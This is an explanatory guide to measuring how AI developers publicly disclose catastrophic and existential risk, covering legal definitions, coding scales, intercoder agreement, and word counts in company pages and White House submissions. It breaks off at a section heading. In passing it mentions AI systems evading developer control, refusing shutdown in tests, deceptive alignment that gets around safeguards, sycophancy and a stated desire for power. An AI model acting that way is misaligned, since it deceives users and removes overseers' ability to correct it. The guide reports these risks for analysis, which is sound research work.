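# How to measure AI developers' public disclosure of catastrophic and existential risk

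## What is being measured, and how statements are coded

Companies that train general-purpose AI models say a good deal publicly about the harm their models might do. These statements appear on the safety pages of their websites, in letters to governments, in reports that accompany new models, in filings for investors and in interviews with chief executives. Researchers, nonprofit organisations and journalists have begun to measure them by counting words, sorting sentences into categories or marking documents against a list of criteria. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit organisation, has experts grade whole companies. Most of these groups want to compare one company with another, or a company's present statements with its earlier ones.

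A final score depends on which texts the coders read and what they count as a catastrophe, but readers rarely see these choices. Another coder might have reached a different result from the same texts.

### Catastrophic and existential risk

Catastrophic risk is the risk of very large-scale harm, such as mass casualties or lasting damage to society. Existential risk is the most severe kind of catastrophic risk, and covers human extinction or humanity permanently losing control over its future.

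Lawmakers have defined catastrophic risk differently. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, defines it as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's most advanced models will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; evading the control of its developer or user; or acting without meaningful human oversight in a way that amounts to a cyberattack or to a crime such as murder or theft. A fall in share prices does not count as property damage.

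Congress set a much higher threshold in 2022, when it defined the terms for federal disaster planning in the U.S. Code's *Title 6—Domestic Security*. Global catastrophic risk covers events that would "significantly harm or set back human civilization at the global scale", and existential risk means only the potential for human extinction. An AI-assisted attack that killed 60 people would be a catastrophe under California law but would fall well below the federal threshold.

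In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, the philosopher Hilary Greaves gives one reason to distinguish extinction from existential catastrophe. Humanity will die out eventually, if only because of the heat death of the universe, so extinction must be a catastrophe only when it comes too early. The wider definition of existential catastrophe also includes futures in which people survive but no longer decide what happens to them.

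The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) uses "loss of control" for scenarios in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. It reports that experts disagree about whether outcomes as severe as extinction are plausible. It excludes "passive" loss of control, where people rely on AI so heavily for important decisions that human control weakens without any system seizing it. A company may use the same phrase for something much less serious, such as a model ignoring an instruction during a test. Researchers who count mentions of loss of control have to decide beforehand which meanings to include.

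### Saying, believing and doing

Disclosure is what a developer has put on the public record about a risk. It is easy to confuse with what its staff believe and what the developer does.

A measure of disclosure covers what companies publish about risk, so a reader who treats it as a measure of safety can misjudge them. Suppose one company spends months testing its models for signs that they could escape control but publishes none of the results, while a competitor runs no tests but writes at length about human extinction. The competitor would rank higher on any measure of disclosure.

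A company's beliefs are harder to measure than its public statements, because its engineers, lawyers and chief executive may disagree and the text they publish is often a compromise. Evidence of what they believe has to come from other sources, such as staff surveys, sworn testimony and internal messages disclosed in court.

California law treats a developer's statements, actions and beliefs separately. A large developer can be penalized for making a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk, and also for failing to follow its own safety framework, the published document that explains how it will identify and respond to severe risks. Its beliefs matter because the ban on misleading statements exempts those made in good faith that were reasonable under the circumstances, so a developer can be wrong about a risk without breaking the law.

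### The kinds of public record

Researchers mainly use seven kinds of records. The table lists the main readers of each kind and the US law most directly relevant to false statements in it.

| Record | Main readers | Law on false statements |
|---|---|---|
| Safety pages on company websites | Customers, journalists, job applicants | Consumer protection law |
| Policy submissions | Officials who draft policy | Federal false-statements statute |
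| Pledges to governments | Governments and the public | Usually no penalty for breaking a voluntary pledge |
| Safety frameworks | Regulators and outside researchers | SB 53, including false claims of compliance |
| System cards (reports on a model's tests, capabilities and risks) | Users and outside researchers | SB 53; consumer protection law |
| Annual reports and other securities filings | Investors | Securities law |
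| Leaders' interviews | The general public | Securities law, where a remark could mislead investors |

Much of this is general law that predates the AI industry. The Federal Trade Commission Act prohibits deceptive commercial practices, and the usual remedy is an order to stop. The federal false-statements statute makes it a crime to knowingly and wilfully tell the government something materially false. Securities law prohibits materially misleading statements to investors, and both regulators and shareholders can sue. Most statements about extinction are vague or mistaken opinions about the future, which none of these laws makes easy to punish.

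SB 53 is more specific. It bans any misleading statement by a developer about catastrophic risk from its frontier models (those trained with more than 10^26 computing operations) or about how it manages that risk, so the ban covers web pages and letters to agencies as well as safety frameworks and system cards. It is less clear whether a chief executive's remark in an interview counts as a statement by the developer.

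The maximum penalty is a modest $1 million per violation. It applies only to large developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million, so it is less than 0.2% of their revenue. Only the state's Attorney General can sue. According to an analysis for the California State Assembly, legislators cut the maximum from $10 million and added the good-faith exception while amending the bill.

Differences in readership matter as much as differences in law. Lawyers drafting a filing have reason to list whatever could go wrong, because an advance warning helps defend the company if investors later sue. Staff writing a policy submission are trying to influence a particular decision. If a company mentions catastrophe often in its filings and seldom on its safety pages, the gap may come entirely from the texts' different purposes. It is therefore safest to compare companies using the same kind of record.

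### The 2023 statement on extinction

The natural baseline for later statements is the *Statement on AI Risk*, which the Center for AI Safety, a US nonprofit, released in May 2023. Its single sentence says that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The chief executives of three AI developers signed it: Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Sam Altman of OpenAI. The New York Times' *AI Poses Risk of Extinction, Industry Leaders Warn* reported that more than 350 executives, researchers and engineers had signed it when it was released. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* states that the organisers confirmed signatories by email or personal contact.

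The statement is unusually useful for measurement because its wording is fixed, its signatories are public, and the leaders of three competing companies accepted the word "extinction" in the same sentence at about the same time. A researcher can compare any later text from those companies with the statement and check whether the word still appears.

The Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement is also weak evidence. The signatories are listed as individuals with their job titles, so the companies themselves signed nothing. Somebody else wrote the sentence, and signing it required little of them. It gives no probability or date, and signatories did not have to accept that their own company's models might be the cause. The Center kept it short to make it easier to voice concern about the most severe risks and to show how many experts shared that concern.

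### Building a coding scheme

A coding scheme is a set of written rules for sorting statements into categories or scoring them. Researchers should first define the corpus, the exact set of texts to read, by a rule chosen before anyone looks at the content. The rule might include every English-language page in the safety section of each developer's website on a given day. Researchers should also save copies, because companies edit their pages without notice. The rule must also state which organizations count as part of each developer. Google DeepMind, for example, belongs to Alphabet, Google's parent, and researchers who read only one company's texts may miss what the other has published.

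The unit of analysis is the thing that gets a code. It can be a sentence, a document, a model release or a company, and the choice can greatly change the result. Suppose a developer has ten documents containing 2,000 sentences in total, and four of those sentences, all in the same document, mention extinction. Extinction then appears in 0.2% of the sentences and 10% of the documents, and the company as a whole is coded as mentioning it. All three results are correct, so a company could publicize whichever one suited it.

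Then the researchers write the categories. The scale below is an illustration made for this text and comes from no published scheme:

- 0: no mention of risk
- 1: unspecified "risks"
- 2: a named catastrophic harm
- 3: extinction or loss of control named
- 4: the same, with a probability or evidence

A sentence such as "we take the risks of advanced AI seriously" would get a 1. A warning that a model might help a novice make a biological weapon would get a 2. The 2023 statement gets a 3 because its comparison with pandemics and nuclear war shows how serious the signatories think the problem is, but not how likely they think it is. A 4 also requires a statement of likelihood, because Bengio and colleagues define risk as the combination of a harm's probability and its severity, and a company that only names extinction has given only the severity.

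Coders need rules for applying this scale. If a document contains sentences at several levels, they need to know whether to record the highest level or the most common one. They also need a rule for reported speech, because "some experts fear extinction" commits a company to much less than "we fear extinction". The scale measures how specific a statement is, not how worried the writer sounds. A company that gave reasons for putting the chance of extinction at one in a million would get a 4, and so would a company that gave reasons for putting it at one in ten. Researchers who care about the difference have to record the writer's position in a separate column.

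Coders should also decide in advance how to treat redactions. Under SB 53, a developer may redact parts of the documents the law requires, to protect trade secrets or public safety among other reasons, but it must describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as those same concerns allow. A redacted passage should get its own code, because a zero would suggest that the company had nothing to say.

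Once the rules are written, two people code the same texts without seeing each other's answers. It helps to remove company names first where possible, because a coder who expects Anthropic to talk about extinction will tend to find it doing so. The coders should practise on texts outside the corpus. If they change a rule partway through, they have to recode the texts they have already coded.

### Measuring agreement

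The obvious check on two coders is the share of statements to which they gave the same code. It flatters them, because two people who guessed would also agree some of the time. The psychologist Jacob Cohen proposed a correction in 1960, in *A Coefficient of Agreement for Nominal Scales*, which researchers now call Cohen's kappa:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

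Kappa is 1 when the coders always agree and 0 when they agree only as often as expected by chance. Chance agreement depends on how often each coder answers yes. In the two invented sets of 50 statements below, the coders answer the question "does this statement mention extinction?"

| | Common mentions | Rare mentions |
|---|---|---|
| Both coders say yes | 20 | 1 |
| Both coders say no | 20 | 45 |
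| Only coder A says yes | 5 | 2 |
| Only coder B says yes | 5 | 2 |
| Observed agreement | 80% | 92% |
| Chance agreement | 50% | 88.7% |
| Kappa | 0.60 | 0.29 |

Where mentions are common, each coder says yes to 25 of the 50 statements, or half. By chance, they would both say yes 0.5 × 0.5 = 25% of the time and both say no another 25%, so chance agreement is 50%. Kappa is then (0.80 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.60.

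Where mentions are rare, each coder says yes to only three statements, or 6%. Chance agreement is now 0.06 × 0.06 + 0.94 × 0.94, or about 0.887, because two people who nearly always say no will nearly always agree. Kappa is (0.92 − 0.887) / (1 − 0.887), or about 0.29. In *The Measurement of Observer Agreement for Categorical Data* (1977), J. Richard Landis and Gary Koch proposed a scale, which they acknowledged was arbitrary, that labels 0.60 "moderate" and 0.29 only "fair".

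Company texts seldom mention extinction, so two coders can agree on most statements and still disagree about which ones mention it. Suppose each coder finds 3 mentions in 50 statements, but only one statement is on both lists. They agree on 92% of the statements. A coder who marked all 50 "no" without reading them would agree with either coder 94% of the time, with a kappa of 0. The matching totals are also misleading. If the statements came from several developers, the two coders might name different companies as the ones that talk about extinction.

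Kappa also has problems with rare categories. Alvan Feinstein and Domenic Cicchetti showed in *High Agreement but Low Kappa* (1990) that it can fall merely because one answer is much more common than the other, even if the coders are no more careless. It is also unstable when the counts are small. If coder B had said yes to one of the two statements that only coder A marked, kappa in the rare set would have risen from 0.29 to 0.54. Researchers should therefore report the full table of agreements and disagreements alongside kappa. They can also add more passages that contain words such as "extinction" or "catastrophic", so that the coders have enough positive cases to test their rules on, as long as nobody uses the enlarged sample to estimate how common such passages are.

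A weighted kappa suits a five-step scale because it treats a disagreement between 3 and 4 as smaller than one between 0 and 4. A high kappa, weighted or not, doesn't mean the categories are good, because two coders may agree perfectly on a rule that confuses a model's refusal to shut down in a test with the end of human control over the world.

Finally, a report should give the denominator, because "three mentions of extinction" could mean three in 50 statements or three in 5,000. The denominator is hardest to choose when documents are missing. If five of eight developers have published a safety framework and three of those frameworks name extinction, then three in eight (the share of all developers) and three in five (the share of those with a framework) are both defensible figures. A developer without a framework should be recorded as missing, because a zero would mean that coders had read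 a framework and found no mention of extinction.

### What silence can mean

A zero on the scale means only that the coders found no disclosure. The company's leaders may not believe in the risk, they may be following legal advice to keep quiet, or they may know something that they don't want the public to know.

The 2023 list of signatories shows how hard it is to infer beliefs from a missing signature. *Statement on AI Extinction*, the post announcing the statement on the web forum LessWrong, noted that executives from Microsoft and Google had signed but nobody from Meta had. CIO Dive found no names from Amazon or from Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Disbelief is a reasonable guess for Meta, since Yann LeCun, its chief AI scientist at the time, had publicly dismissed such fears. A reader can infer almost nothing from the list about people at Amazon, who may have disagreed,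 been told not to sign, or never been asked.

Silence about a risk is more informative when the speaker has discussed that risk before, but it is still ambiguous. In February 2015 Sam Altman wrote on his personal blog that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. In his September 2024 essay *The Intelligence Age*, he did not mention extinction, and the only downside he specified was change in the labour market. A coder would give the blog post a 3 and the essay a 1. Altman may have changed his mind in those nine years, but he had also become the head of a large company with investors and regulators to think about, and the essay was about the benefits of AI. We cannot tell from the two texts alone which of these mattered most.

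Developers may say less about catastrophic risk out of legal caution, now that California penalises misleading statements about it. Readers of *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does*, another LessWrong post, argued over whether the penalties would have this effect. One replied that companies already had reasons to avoid the subject. Another thought the penalty did good as long as developers were also required to say something reasonably detailed. Large developers must publish summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments, so they cannot lawfully stay silent altogether. But this duty covers only catastrophes as California defines them, and a developer could comply in full without mentioning human extinction.

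Developers disclose some risks to governments rather than to the public. Large developers must send California's Office of Emergency Services summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from the internal use of their models, and the law exempts those reports from public records requests. A company may therefore have given the state a detailed description of a danger and still score zero on a measure that uses only public documents.

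Researchers can narrow down why a company left out a risk by comparing several of its records from the same period. If its policy staff write about extinction in a letter to a government agency and its lawyers omit it from a filing a month later, the omission is better explained by the audience or legal exposure than by disbelief. Concealment is harder to establish because it requires evidence from inside the company that people there knew of a specific danger and chose to withhold it. Until such evidence appears, a careful coder will record the omission as a zero and leave the reason blank.

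## What company safety pages say

People looking up a developer's views on risk will probably start with the safety pages on its website. For *What is Safety?*, one of the first academic studies of such pages, De, Lima and Zou (2026) read 75 documents from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. They used critical discourse analysis, a method of close reading that examines how wording gives some people authority and makes particular arrangements look normal. They did not give scores.

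### Choosing the documents

De and colleagues chose the three companies for their share of the chatbot market. They left out Microsoft because most of its documents were written for business customers, and Perplexity because they considered it a search engine. Their sample also lacks Meta, so it may not show how a company more sceptical about extinction risk writes about safety.

The researchers used Google to search each company's own domain for pages containing any of seven words: harm, responsibility, trust, safety, transparency, accountability and mitigation. They took the top 25 results for each company and removed duplicates, broken pages, irrelevant content and anything by outside authors. The final set, collected by July 2025, contained 38 updates, 28 opinion or perspective pieces and 9 help or research documents.

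The search terms don't include "risk", "catastrophe" or "extinction", and Google's ranking decided which pages made the top 25, even for Google's competitors. The total is also puzzling, because three lists of 25 make exactly 75, and removing any documents should have left fewer. The researchers don't say whether they replaced the ones they removed, and the documents they cite are numbered as high as 126. They put their dataset and codebook online, so another team could check.

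They deliberately define safety broadly, to include fair access and accountability as well as protection from harm. Fearnley and Habli argue in *Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence* that the meaning of "safety" in AI has already expanded to cover milder harms and new kinds of harm. A company can therefore publish more about safety without saying anything more about catastrophe. ConductAtlas, a commercial service that automatically tracks changes to company policies, summarises OpenAI's main safety page as covering harmful content, private information, child safety, bias and disinformation. Its September 2026 summary mentions no catastrophic harm, but a summary is not an adequate basis for coding the page.

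### From a passage to a finding

De and colleagues first labelled the topics in each document, using codes such as "Developer Responsibility" and "Enforcement Limitations". They then examined the language, including metaphors and the ways companies justify themselves. Finally, they compared documents across companies, looking at what the writers had left out and whom they put in charge.

De and colleagues quote OpenAI's *Our approach to AI safety* (2023), in which the company writes about testing before release that "there is a limit to what we can learn in a lab". OpenAI presents safety here as something nobody can finish in advance, which fits the researchers' code "Dynamicity". Anthropic similarly described its approach as "still evolving", and Google wrote that AI's risks "will change over time". The researchers conclude that all three companies describe safety as a continuing process,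 and that stressing unpredictability gives the companies leeway when something fails.

The description also fits a chart that OpenAI (2025) published after the researchers had finished collecting their sample, which arranges the company's safeguards in stages from model design to monitoring after release. The conclusion about leeway is harder to check, because OpenAI may be right that laboratory tests miss a lot, and the method doesn't test that claim.

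Two of the researchers independently coded five randomly chosen documents per company, revised the codebook and repeated the exercise. The first author then coded the whole set alone. The researchers report no figure for intercoder agreement and acknowledge that their readings are interpretive and can't be generalised. Readers can check the quotations themselves but have less reason to rely on the conclusions drawn from them.

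### Authority and responsibility

De and colleagues' main finding is that the companies spread responsibility widely and leave accountability vague. They define responsibility as the duty to prevent future harm, and accountability as the obligation to explain and justify harm that has already happened. Google asked governments and civil society for "concrete, context-specific guidance" and warned about users trusting AI output too much. OpenAI called on policymakers and developers to work together. None of the passages they quote makes clear who would face consequences after an accident.

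Authority stays mostly with the companies. OpenAI's charter said the company had to be at the cutting edge of AI to influence its effects on society, because "policy and safety advocacy alone would be insufficient". OpenAI also set up a Safety and Security Committee that included its own chief executive. Anthropic pointed to its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body meant to help it achieve its public benefit mission. Google argued that self-regulation and co-regulation worked best in the vast majority of cases.

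The evidence for this reading varies in strength. Google also wrote that leaving certain highly consequential decisions to companies would be "undemocratic", which De and colleagues interpret as strengthening Google's authority over all other decisions. They cite Anthropic's request for "surgical" regulation as resistance to regulation, although the same document urged governments to act promptly. If asking for oversight and opposing it both count as claims to authority, it is hard to imagine a text that would count against the theory. Google's advice that governments leave general liability rules alone until thorough research had shown that existing law had failed is stronger evidence, because a developer stands to gain from such a delay.

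### Catastrophic risk in the study

De and colleagues found that the companies list harms ranging from bias to existential threats and draw comparisons with dangerous industries. Anthropic, for example, likened AI evaluations to radiation monitoring at nuclear power stations and flight tests for new aircraft. The researchers argue that such language creates "a landscape dominated by hypothetical threats" and leaves practical mitigation largely unaddressed. The claim about mitigation fits poorly with their own findings, since they describe Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, which guard against attempts to make a model give forbidden answers, and its Clio system, which looks for coordinated misuse across many conversations.

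They also don't separate catastrophic from existential risk. Under "existential threats", they quote a passage about terrorists or governments using AI to make bioweapons, which could kill many people without threatening humanity's survival. They don't report how many of the 75 documents mention a catastrophe, which company does so most often, or whether any company gives a probability.

This is partly because of the question they started with. They draw on critics who think talk of extinction distracts from harm AI is already doing. *Catastrophic Yet Beneficial*, Molina Avila's dissertation on how OpenAI presents AI risk, raises a similar concern. Someone who worries instead that companies say too little about extinction would need the missing counts.

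### Coding the pages

The 0–4 scale from the previous section can supply part of what is missing. A text scores 1 if it mentions unspecified risks, 2 if it names a catastrophe, 3 if it names extinction or loss of control, and 4 if it also gives a probability or evidence for either of those. The table applies the scale to five texts: OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* and its 2023 statement, Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023), and two Google documents.

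| Text | Date of the text read | Quotation | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, *How we think* | 16 June 2026 | "irrecoverable loss of human thriving" | 3 |
| OpenAI, 2023 statement | 5 April 2023 | "these tools come with real risks" | 1 |
| Anthropic, *Core views* | 29 July 2026 | "we cannot control or dictate values to a system" | 3 |
| Google, document 58 in De and colleagues | By July 2025 | "misuse, and unintended or unforeseen consequences" | 1 |
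| Google, document 63 in De and colleagues | By July 2025 | "ethical (and at the extreme, existential) questions" | 1 |

The codes for Google and for OpenAI's 2023 statement apply only to the quoted passages. All five codes are one reader's judgement, and no second coder has checked them.

OpenAI's score of 3 is debatable. OpenAI refers to an "irrecoverable" loss for humanity, which fits the definition of an existential catastrophe, though its page never uses the word "extinction". OpenAI also warns that misaligned AI might "undermine human control". A coder scoring each sentence separately could reasonably give both statements a 2, since undermining control might mean only that a model disobeys its user.

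Anthropic gets a 3 because it describes a pessimistic scenario in which nobody can control systems more capable than people. It doesn't get a 4 because it assigns no probabilities to its optimistic, intermediate and pessimistic scenarios. It uses the phrase "more likely than not" for its forecast of rapid AI progress, not for any of these scenarios. A lenient coder might still award the 4 for evidence, because Anthropic mentions that existing models have shown sycophancy and "a stated desire for power".

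In Document 63, Google used "existential" about earlier technologies, in a discussion that went on to genetic engineering and nuclear power. A simple word count would have wrongly recorded this as a warning about AI, so coders have to read the whole sentence. De and colleagues report that another Google document does warn of deceptive alignment, in which an AI system recognises that its aims conflict with human instructions and deliberately gets around safeguards. They only paraphrase the warning, so it can't be coded, but its existence means that the two scores of 1 probably understate what Google has disclosed.

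### What the codes leave out

OpenAI and Anthropic both get a 3 but draw very different conclusions. OpenAI argues that AI is improving in a continuous series of steps, so releasing each system helps developers learn how to make the next one safe. Anthropic writes that in the pessimistic scenario "we must not develop or deploy very advanced AI systems", and that its job would then be to sound the alarm.

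OpenAI's argument depends on the next model being enough like the last one. The blogger thezvi objects in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy* that important changes may occur between models, after which the old precautions stop working. If so, a company that waits to see harm before tightening its safeguards will act too late. OpenAI partly concedes this, calling lessons from earlier models "useful but not definitive". The scale doesn't measure this disagreement because both sides accept that the danger exists and disagree about what to do.

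Close reading can also find omissions. In *Anthropic*, his notes on *Core views*, Andy Matuschak complains that Anthropic doesn't discuss how its actions will affect other developers, or the incentives of its founders, funders and employees, all of whom may gain from moving faster. His criticism is fair on incentives but slightly too strong on other developers, because Anthropic does warn that competitive races could push companies to release untrustworthy systems and that safety research might itself speed up the release of dangerous technology.

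Edits to a page can matter even when they leave its code unchanged. OpenAI published *How we think* in early 2025, and thezvi copied out a passage about GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI at first withheld for fear of misuse. In that copy, OpenAI described its approach at the time as "a level of caution disproportionate to their apparent power". By 16 June 2026 the phrase was "outsized caution relative to their apparent power", which sounds a little less like admitting that OpenAI overreacted.

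That passage had already caused a dispute. Fortune (2025) reported that Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, accused the company of rewriting its history. Brundage argued that OpenAI's staged release of GPT-2 was an early example of the gradual approach the company now recommends. The later edit may or may not be a response to him.

OpenAI's main safety page changes more often. ConductAtlas recorded updates on 28 May, 19 August and 5 September 2026. In August OpenAI replaced several featured publications, including its safety framework from April 2025, with newer material such as a piece on pacing model development. In September it moved some system cards behind a "Load more" button. ConductAtlas judged that neither change altered OpenAI's commitments, but a researcher who built a corpus from the featured links would have collected different documents before and after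 19 August.

### The company's view or the chief executive's

OpenAI and Anthropic describe these outcomes without giving numerical probabilities. One proposal would have every developer publish its leadership's estimates of the chance that AI kills more than a billion people and the chance that the company's own models do so. Each developer would give separate figures for an AI takeover and for terrorists using AI, and link to them whenever it used the word "catastrophe". Optimistic estimates would also satisfy the proposal, because they would still let outsiders see where the companies disagree.

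Critics reply, with some justification, that chief executives already say these things in interviews, where far more people hear them. Anthropic's Dario Amodei has put the chance of AI going catastrophically wrong for human civilization as high as 25%, which is more specific than anything in the passages coded above. If companies had to publish an official page, their lawyers might make it vaguer than the interviews.

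Executives' statements can differ so much from the company's own that one is a poor substitute for the other. In April 2023 OpenAI wrote of "real risks", comparing its tools with "any technology". The next month its chief executive, Sam Altman, signed the statement on extinction risk from AI. A researcher would have coded OpenAI as a 1 from the April line alone and Altman as a 3 from his signature alone. Interviews also don't show whether the rest of the leadership agrees, and the company can drop an executive's risk estimate when that executive leaves. Researchers should code interviews, but record them separately from the company's own statements.

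The other objection is that candour could hurt a company if no others try it. Customers might prefer a competitor that dismissed the danger, and regulators might target the company that admitted it. Anthropic's experience counts a little against this, since it has kept a page warning of catastrophe online for more than three years and remains a leading developer. But nobody knows how many customers it lost, and a published probability could frighten them more than a general warning does. Companies could reduce the risk by publishing on the same day, if competition law allowed them to coordinate. Rival chief executives signed a joint statement in 2023, but they did not have to give any figures.

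The fear of selective regulation seems less justified now that California has SB 53, because a company can't avoid the law by not mentioning extinction. A detailed safety page still gives the state's Attorney General more statements to challenge than a vague one, but the law's good-faith exception should protect an honest estimate.

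## Word counts in company statements and in submissions to the White House

Close reading is slow, and its results depend partly on the reader. A dictionary count is much faster. A researcher lists words, counts how often they appear in a set of texts and divides by the total length of the texts. Journalists have used such counts to argue that Anthropic talks about danger far more than OpenAI does, and that developers avoid the subject when they write to the White House.

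### How a dictionary count works

The usual result is a rate per 1,000 words:

rate = 1,000 × matches / total words

A 4,000-word speech with 12 matches has a rate of 3 per 1,000 words. Because a computer does the counting, two researchers with the same list and texts will get the same number, so intercoder agreement isn't a problem. They use their judgement earlier, when they draw up the list and decide whether "risk" also covers "risky" and "high-risk", whether to count footnotes and the names of organisations, and what to do about words with several meanings. For example, a search for "control" in an AI company's policy papers will return many mentions of export controls.

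The rate also depends on how researchers average across documents. Suppose a chief executive publishes one 20,000-word essay with 200 matches. He also publishes 100 short posts, which total 5,000 words and contain no matches. If a researcher pools all the text, the rate is 8 matches per 1,000 words. If she calculates a rate for each document and averages those, it is about 0.1, because 100 of the 101 documents score zero.

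A careful researcher also reads a sample of the matches to see how many are about the intended subject (the word list's precision). Reading passages without a match shows how much relevant material the list missed, which gives its recall. Without these checks, a rate shows only how often a company uses certain words.

### The Financial Times count

In June 2026 the Financial Times counted words in texts by Anthropic and OpenAI. The US government had just barred foreigners from using Anthropic's newest models, Mythos and Fable, and people in the industry were asking whether Anthropic's own statements had led to the ban. Digital Today, a South Korean technology news site, reported the newspaper's results secondhand, from Ars Technica.

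The newspaper looked for terms related to risk, regulation and safety in what the companies and their chief executives had published that year. Anthropic and Dario Amodei used such terms an average of 5 times per 1,000 words, while OpenAI and Sam Altman used them 0.6 times. Digital Today also gives totals for three of the words.

| Word | Anthropic | OpenAI | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk | 336 | 30 | 11 to 1 |
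| Safeguard | 121 | 33 | 4 to 1 |
| Vulnerability | 128 | 10 | 13 to 1 |

Anthropic's texts were official statements, social media posts and contributed articles. Digital Today doesn't list OpenAI's texts, and it doesn't give the full word list or the total number of words. It also doesn't explain how the newspaper averaged its results, which could matter a lot when the texts mix long essays with short posts.

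The match counts and rates give a rough minimum for the amount of text the newspaper searched. If it pooled all the text and its list included all three words, Anthropic's 585 matches at 5 per 1,000 words imply at least 117,000 words, and OpenAI's 73 matches at 0.6 per 1,000 imply at least 122,000. Any other words on the list would add matches and raise these estimates.

One essay may account for a substantial part of Anthropic's total. In January 2026 its chief executive, Amodei, published *The Adolescence of Technology*, which has roughly 22,000 words and, according to the blogger Dubach, sorts the risks of AI into five categories, from misaligned systems to economic disruption. If the newspaper included the essay, it could make up almost a fifth of the minimum corpus. Amodei published it under his own name, which is a reason to report his texts separately from the company's.

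None of the three words is specific to catastrophe. Developers use "safeguard" for measures against all sorts of misuse, from fraud to bomb-making. "Vulnerability" is a worse indicator, because Anthropic had introduced Mythos as a model that could find serious vulnerabilities in software, so many of the 128 matches may just describe the product. A list that includes "regulation" will also count statements from companies that oppose it. In 2025 OpenAI complained to the White House that a "patchwork of regulations risks bogging down innovation", which would count as two matches on a list containing "regulation" and "risk".

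The gap between the two companies' counts is so wide that Anthropic very probably wrote more about danger than OpenAI. The counts don't show how much more it wrote about catastrophe, because a warning about human extinction and a note about a software bug each count as one match. With only two companies in the comparison, it is also impossible to tell whether Anthropic was unusually vocal or OpenAI unusually quiet.

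### The word "safety" in the 2025 submissions

A better comparison would use texts that several companies wrote for the same reader at the same time. In February 2025 the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy asked the public what a national AI Action Plan should include. The consultation closed on 15 March, and NITRD, the federal programme that coordinates information technology research, published 10,068 responses.

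The companies knew the administration's priorities when they wrote their submissions. Axios' *How tech is weighing in on Trump 2.0's AI stance* (2025) reported that the administration was dismantling or reshaping the previous government's safety-focused policy and had made beating China a priority. A month before the submission deadline, Vice President J.D. Vance had told a summit in Paris that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the AI future.

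The Platformer newsletter column *America crafts an AI action plan* checked four companies' submissions to the White House for the word "safety". It reported that the word appeared once in OpenAI's, once in Google's and never in Meta's, and that Anthropic's used it only in connection with the AI Safety Institute, a government body that tested models. The columnist, whose boyfriend works at Anthropic, concluded that the companies had taken Vance's point.

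The count for OpenAI is too low. In its submission of 13 March, OpenAI (2025) used "safety" three times: once in the name of the AI Safety Institute, once about "safety and security standards bodies", and once in asking foreign regulators for "pro-growth safety and security policies". The columnist's conclusion still holds, because none of the three passages describes a danger from AI. But the correction triples the company's rate, as it would in any table that used the number.

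Anthropic (2025) also used the word three times outside web addresses, twice in the names of institutes and once in a report title in a footnote. Neither company wrote "catastrophic", "existential" or "extinction", so a researcher who counted only those words would have recorded no disclosure from either.

### Weapons under another name

Both companies did mention severe harm, as a matter of national security. OpenAI asked the government to give developers tools and classified intelligence to deal with "national security risks that are exacerbated by frontier models (e.g., cyber, CBRN)". OpenAI names chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons only in that parenthesis, without an example or test result. The passage is in a section where OpenAI asks for a voluntary partnership with the government and protection from state laws on the security of advanced models.

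Anthropic went further, saying it expected dramatic advances within two to four years in areas including biological weapons and cybersecurity. It reported that its newest model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, showed "concerning improvements" in its ability to support parts of biological weapons development, and said that government institutes in the US and Britain had helped confirm this. It also reported that R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, had answered most of Anthropic's questions about turning biology into a weapon, even when the malicious purpose was obvious. It wrote that if evidence showed critical risks to national security, the law should require developers to test for them.

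Mentions of loss of control are much harder to find. Anthropic recommended a study of security requirements "to ensure sufficient control over and security of highly agentic models", meaning models that act on their own over many steps. The recommendation ends a list of measures against spies and thieves, so a reader could easily think it was about preventing model theft. OpenAI wrote that the industry was approaching artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people, but didn't discuss whether people would be able to control it.

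Counts of the word "risk" are no better a guide. OpenAI's 15-page submission contains "risk" or "risks" 15 times, again excluding web addresses, and Anthropic's 10-page submission contains them 12 times. The table sorts these uses by subject, based on one reader's judgement.

| What the "risk" is | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Dangers from advanced AI models | 3 | 5 |
| Use of DeepSeek's models | 2 | 0 |
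| Smuggled chips and stolen technology | 6 | 4 |
| Other, such as state laws or energy supply | 4 | 3 |

About 20% of the uses of "risk" in OpenAI's text and 42% in Anthropic's refer to the dangers of advanced models. In the Financial Times count, Anthropic used the word 11 times as often as OpenAI. In the White House submissions, OpenAI used it more often in total, and both companies used it about once a page. One document from each company can't overturn the newspaper's result, but the two companies used the word at far more similar rates when they wrote to the same officials about the same plan.

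Recall is the more serious problem. Anthropic's sentence about Claude and biological weapons is the most specific disclosure in either document, but it doesn't contain "risk", "safeguard" or "vulnerability". It contains "safety" only because it names the institutes that took part in the tests.

Adding words such as "biological", "cyber" and "national security" to the list would find the missing passages, but it would also find many irrelevant ones, so someone would still have to read the matches. The stem "biolog" appears four times in Anthropic's text, once in a remark that future AI may match Nobel Prize winners in biology. OpenAI described its right to train on copyrighted books as a matter of national security, and it used "cyber security" when complaining about slow approval of government software.

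On the 0–4 scale used earlier in this text, both submissions get a 2 for naming a catastrophic harm. OpenAI's barely qualifies, because it names the harm only in a parenthesis. Anthropic's includes a test result about biological weapons, but evidence raises the score only if it concerns extinction or loss of control. A researcher who expects many texts of this kind should add a level between 2 and 3.

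### Sorting 10,068 responses with a language model

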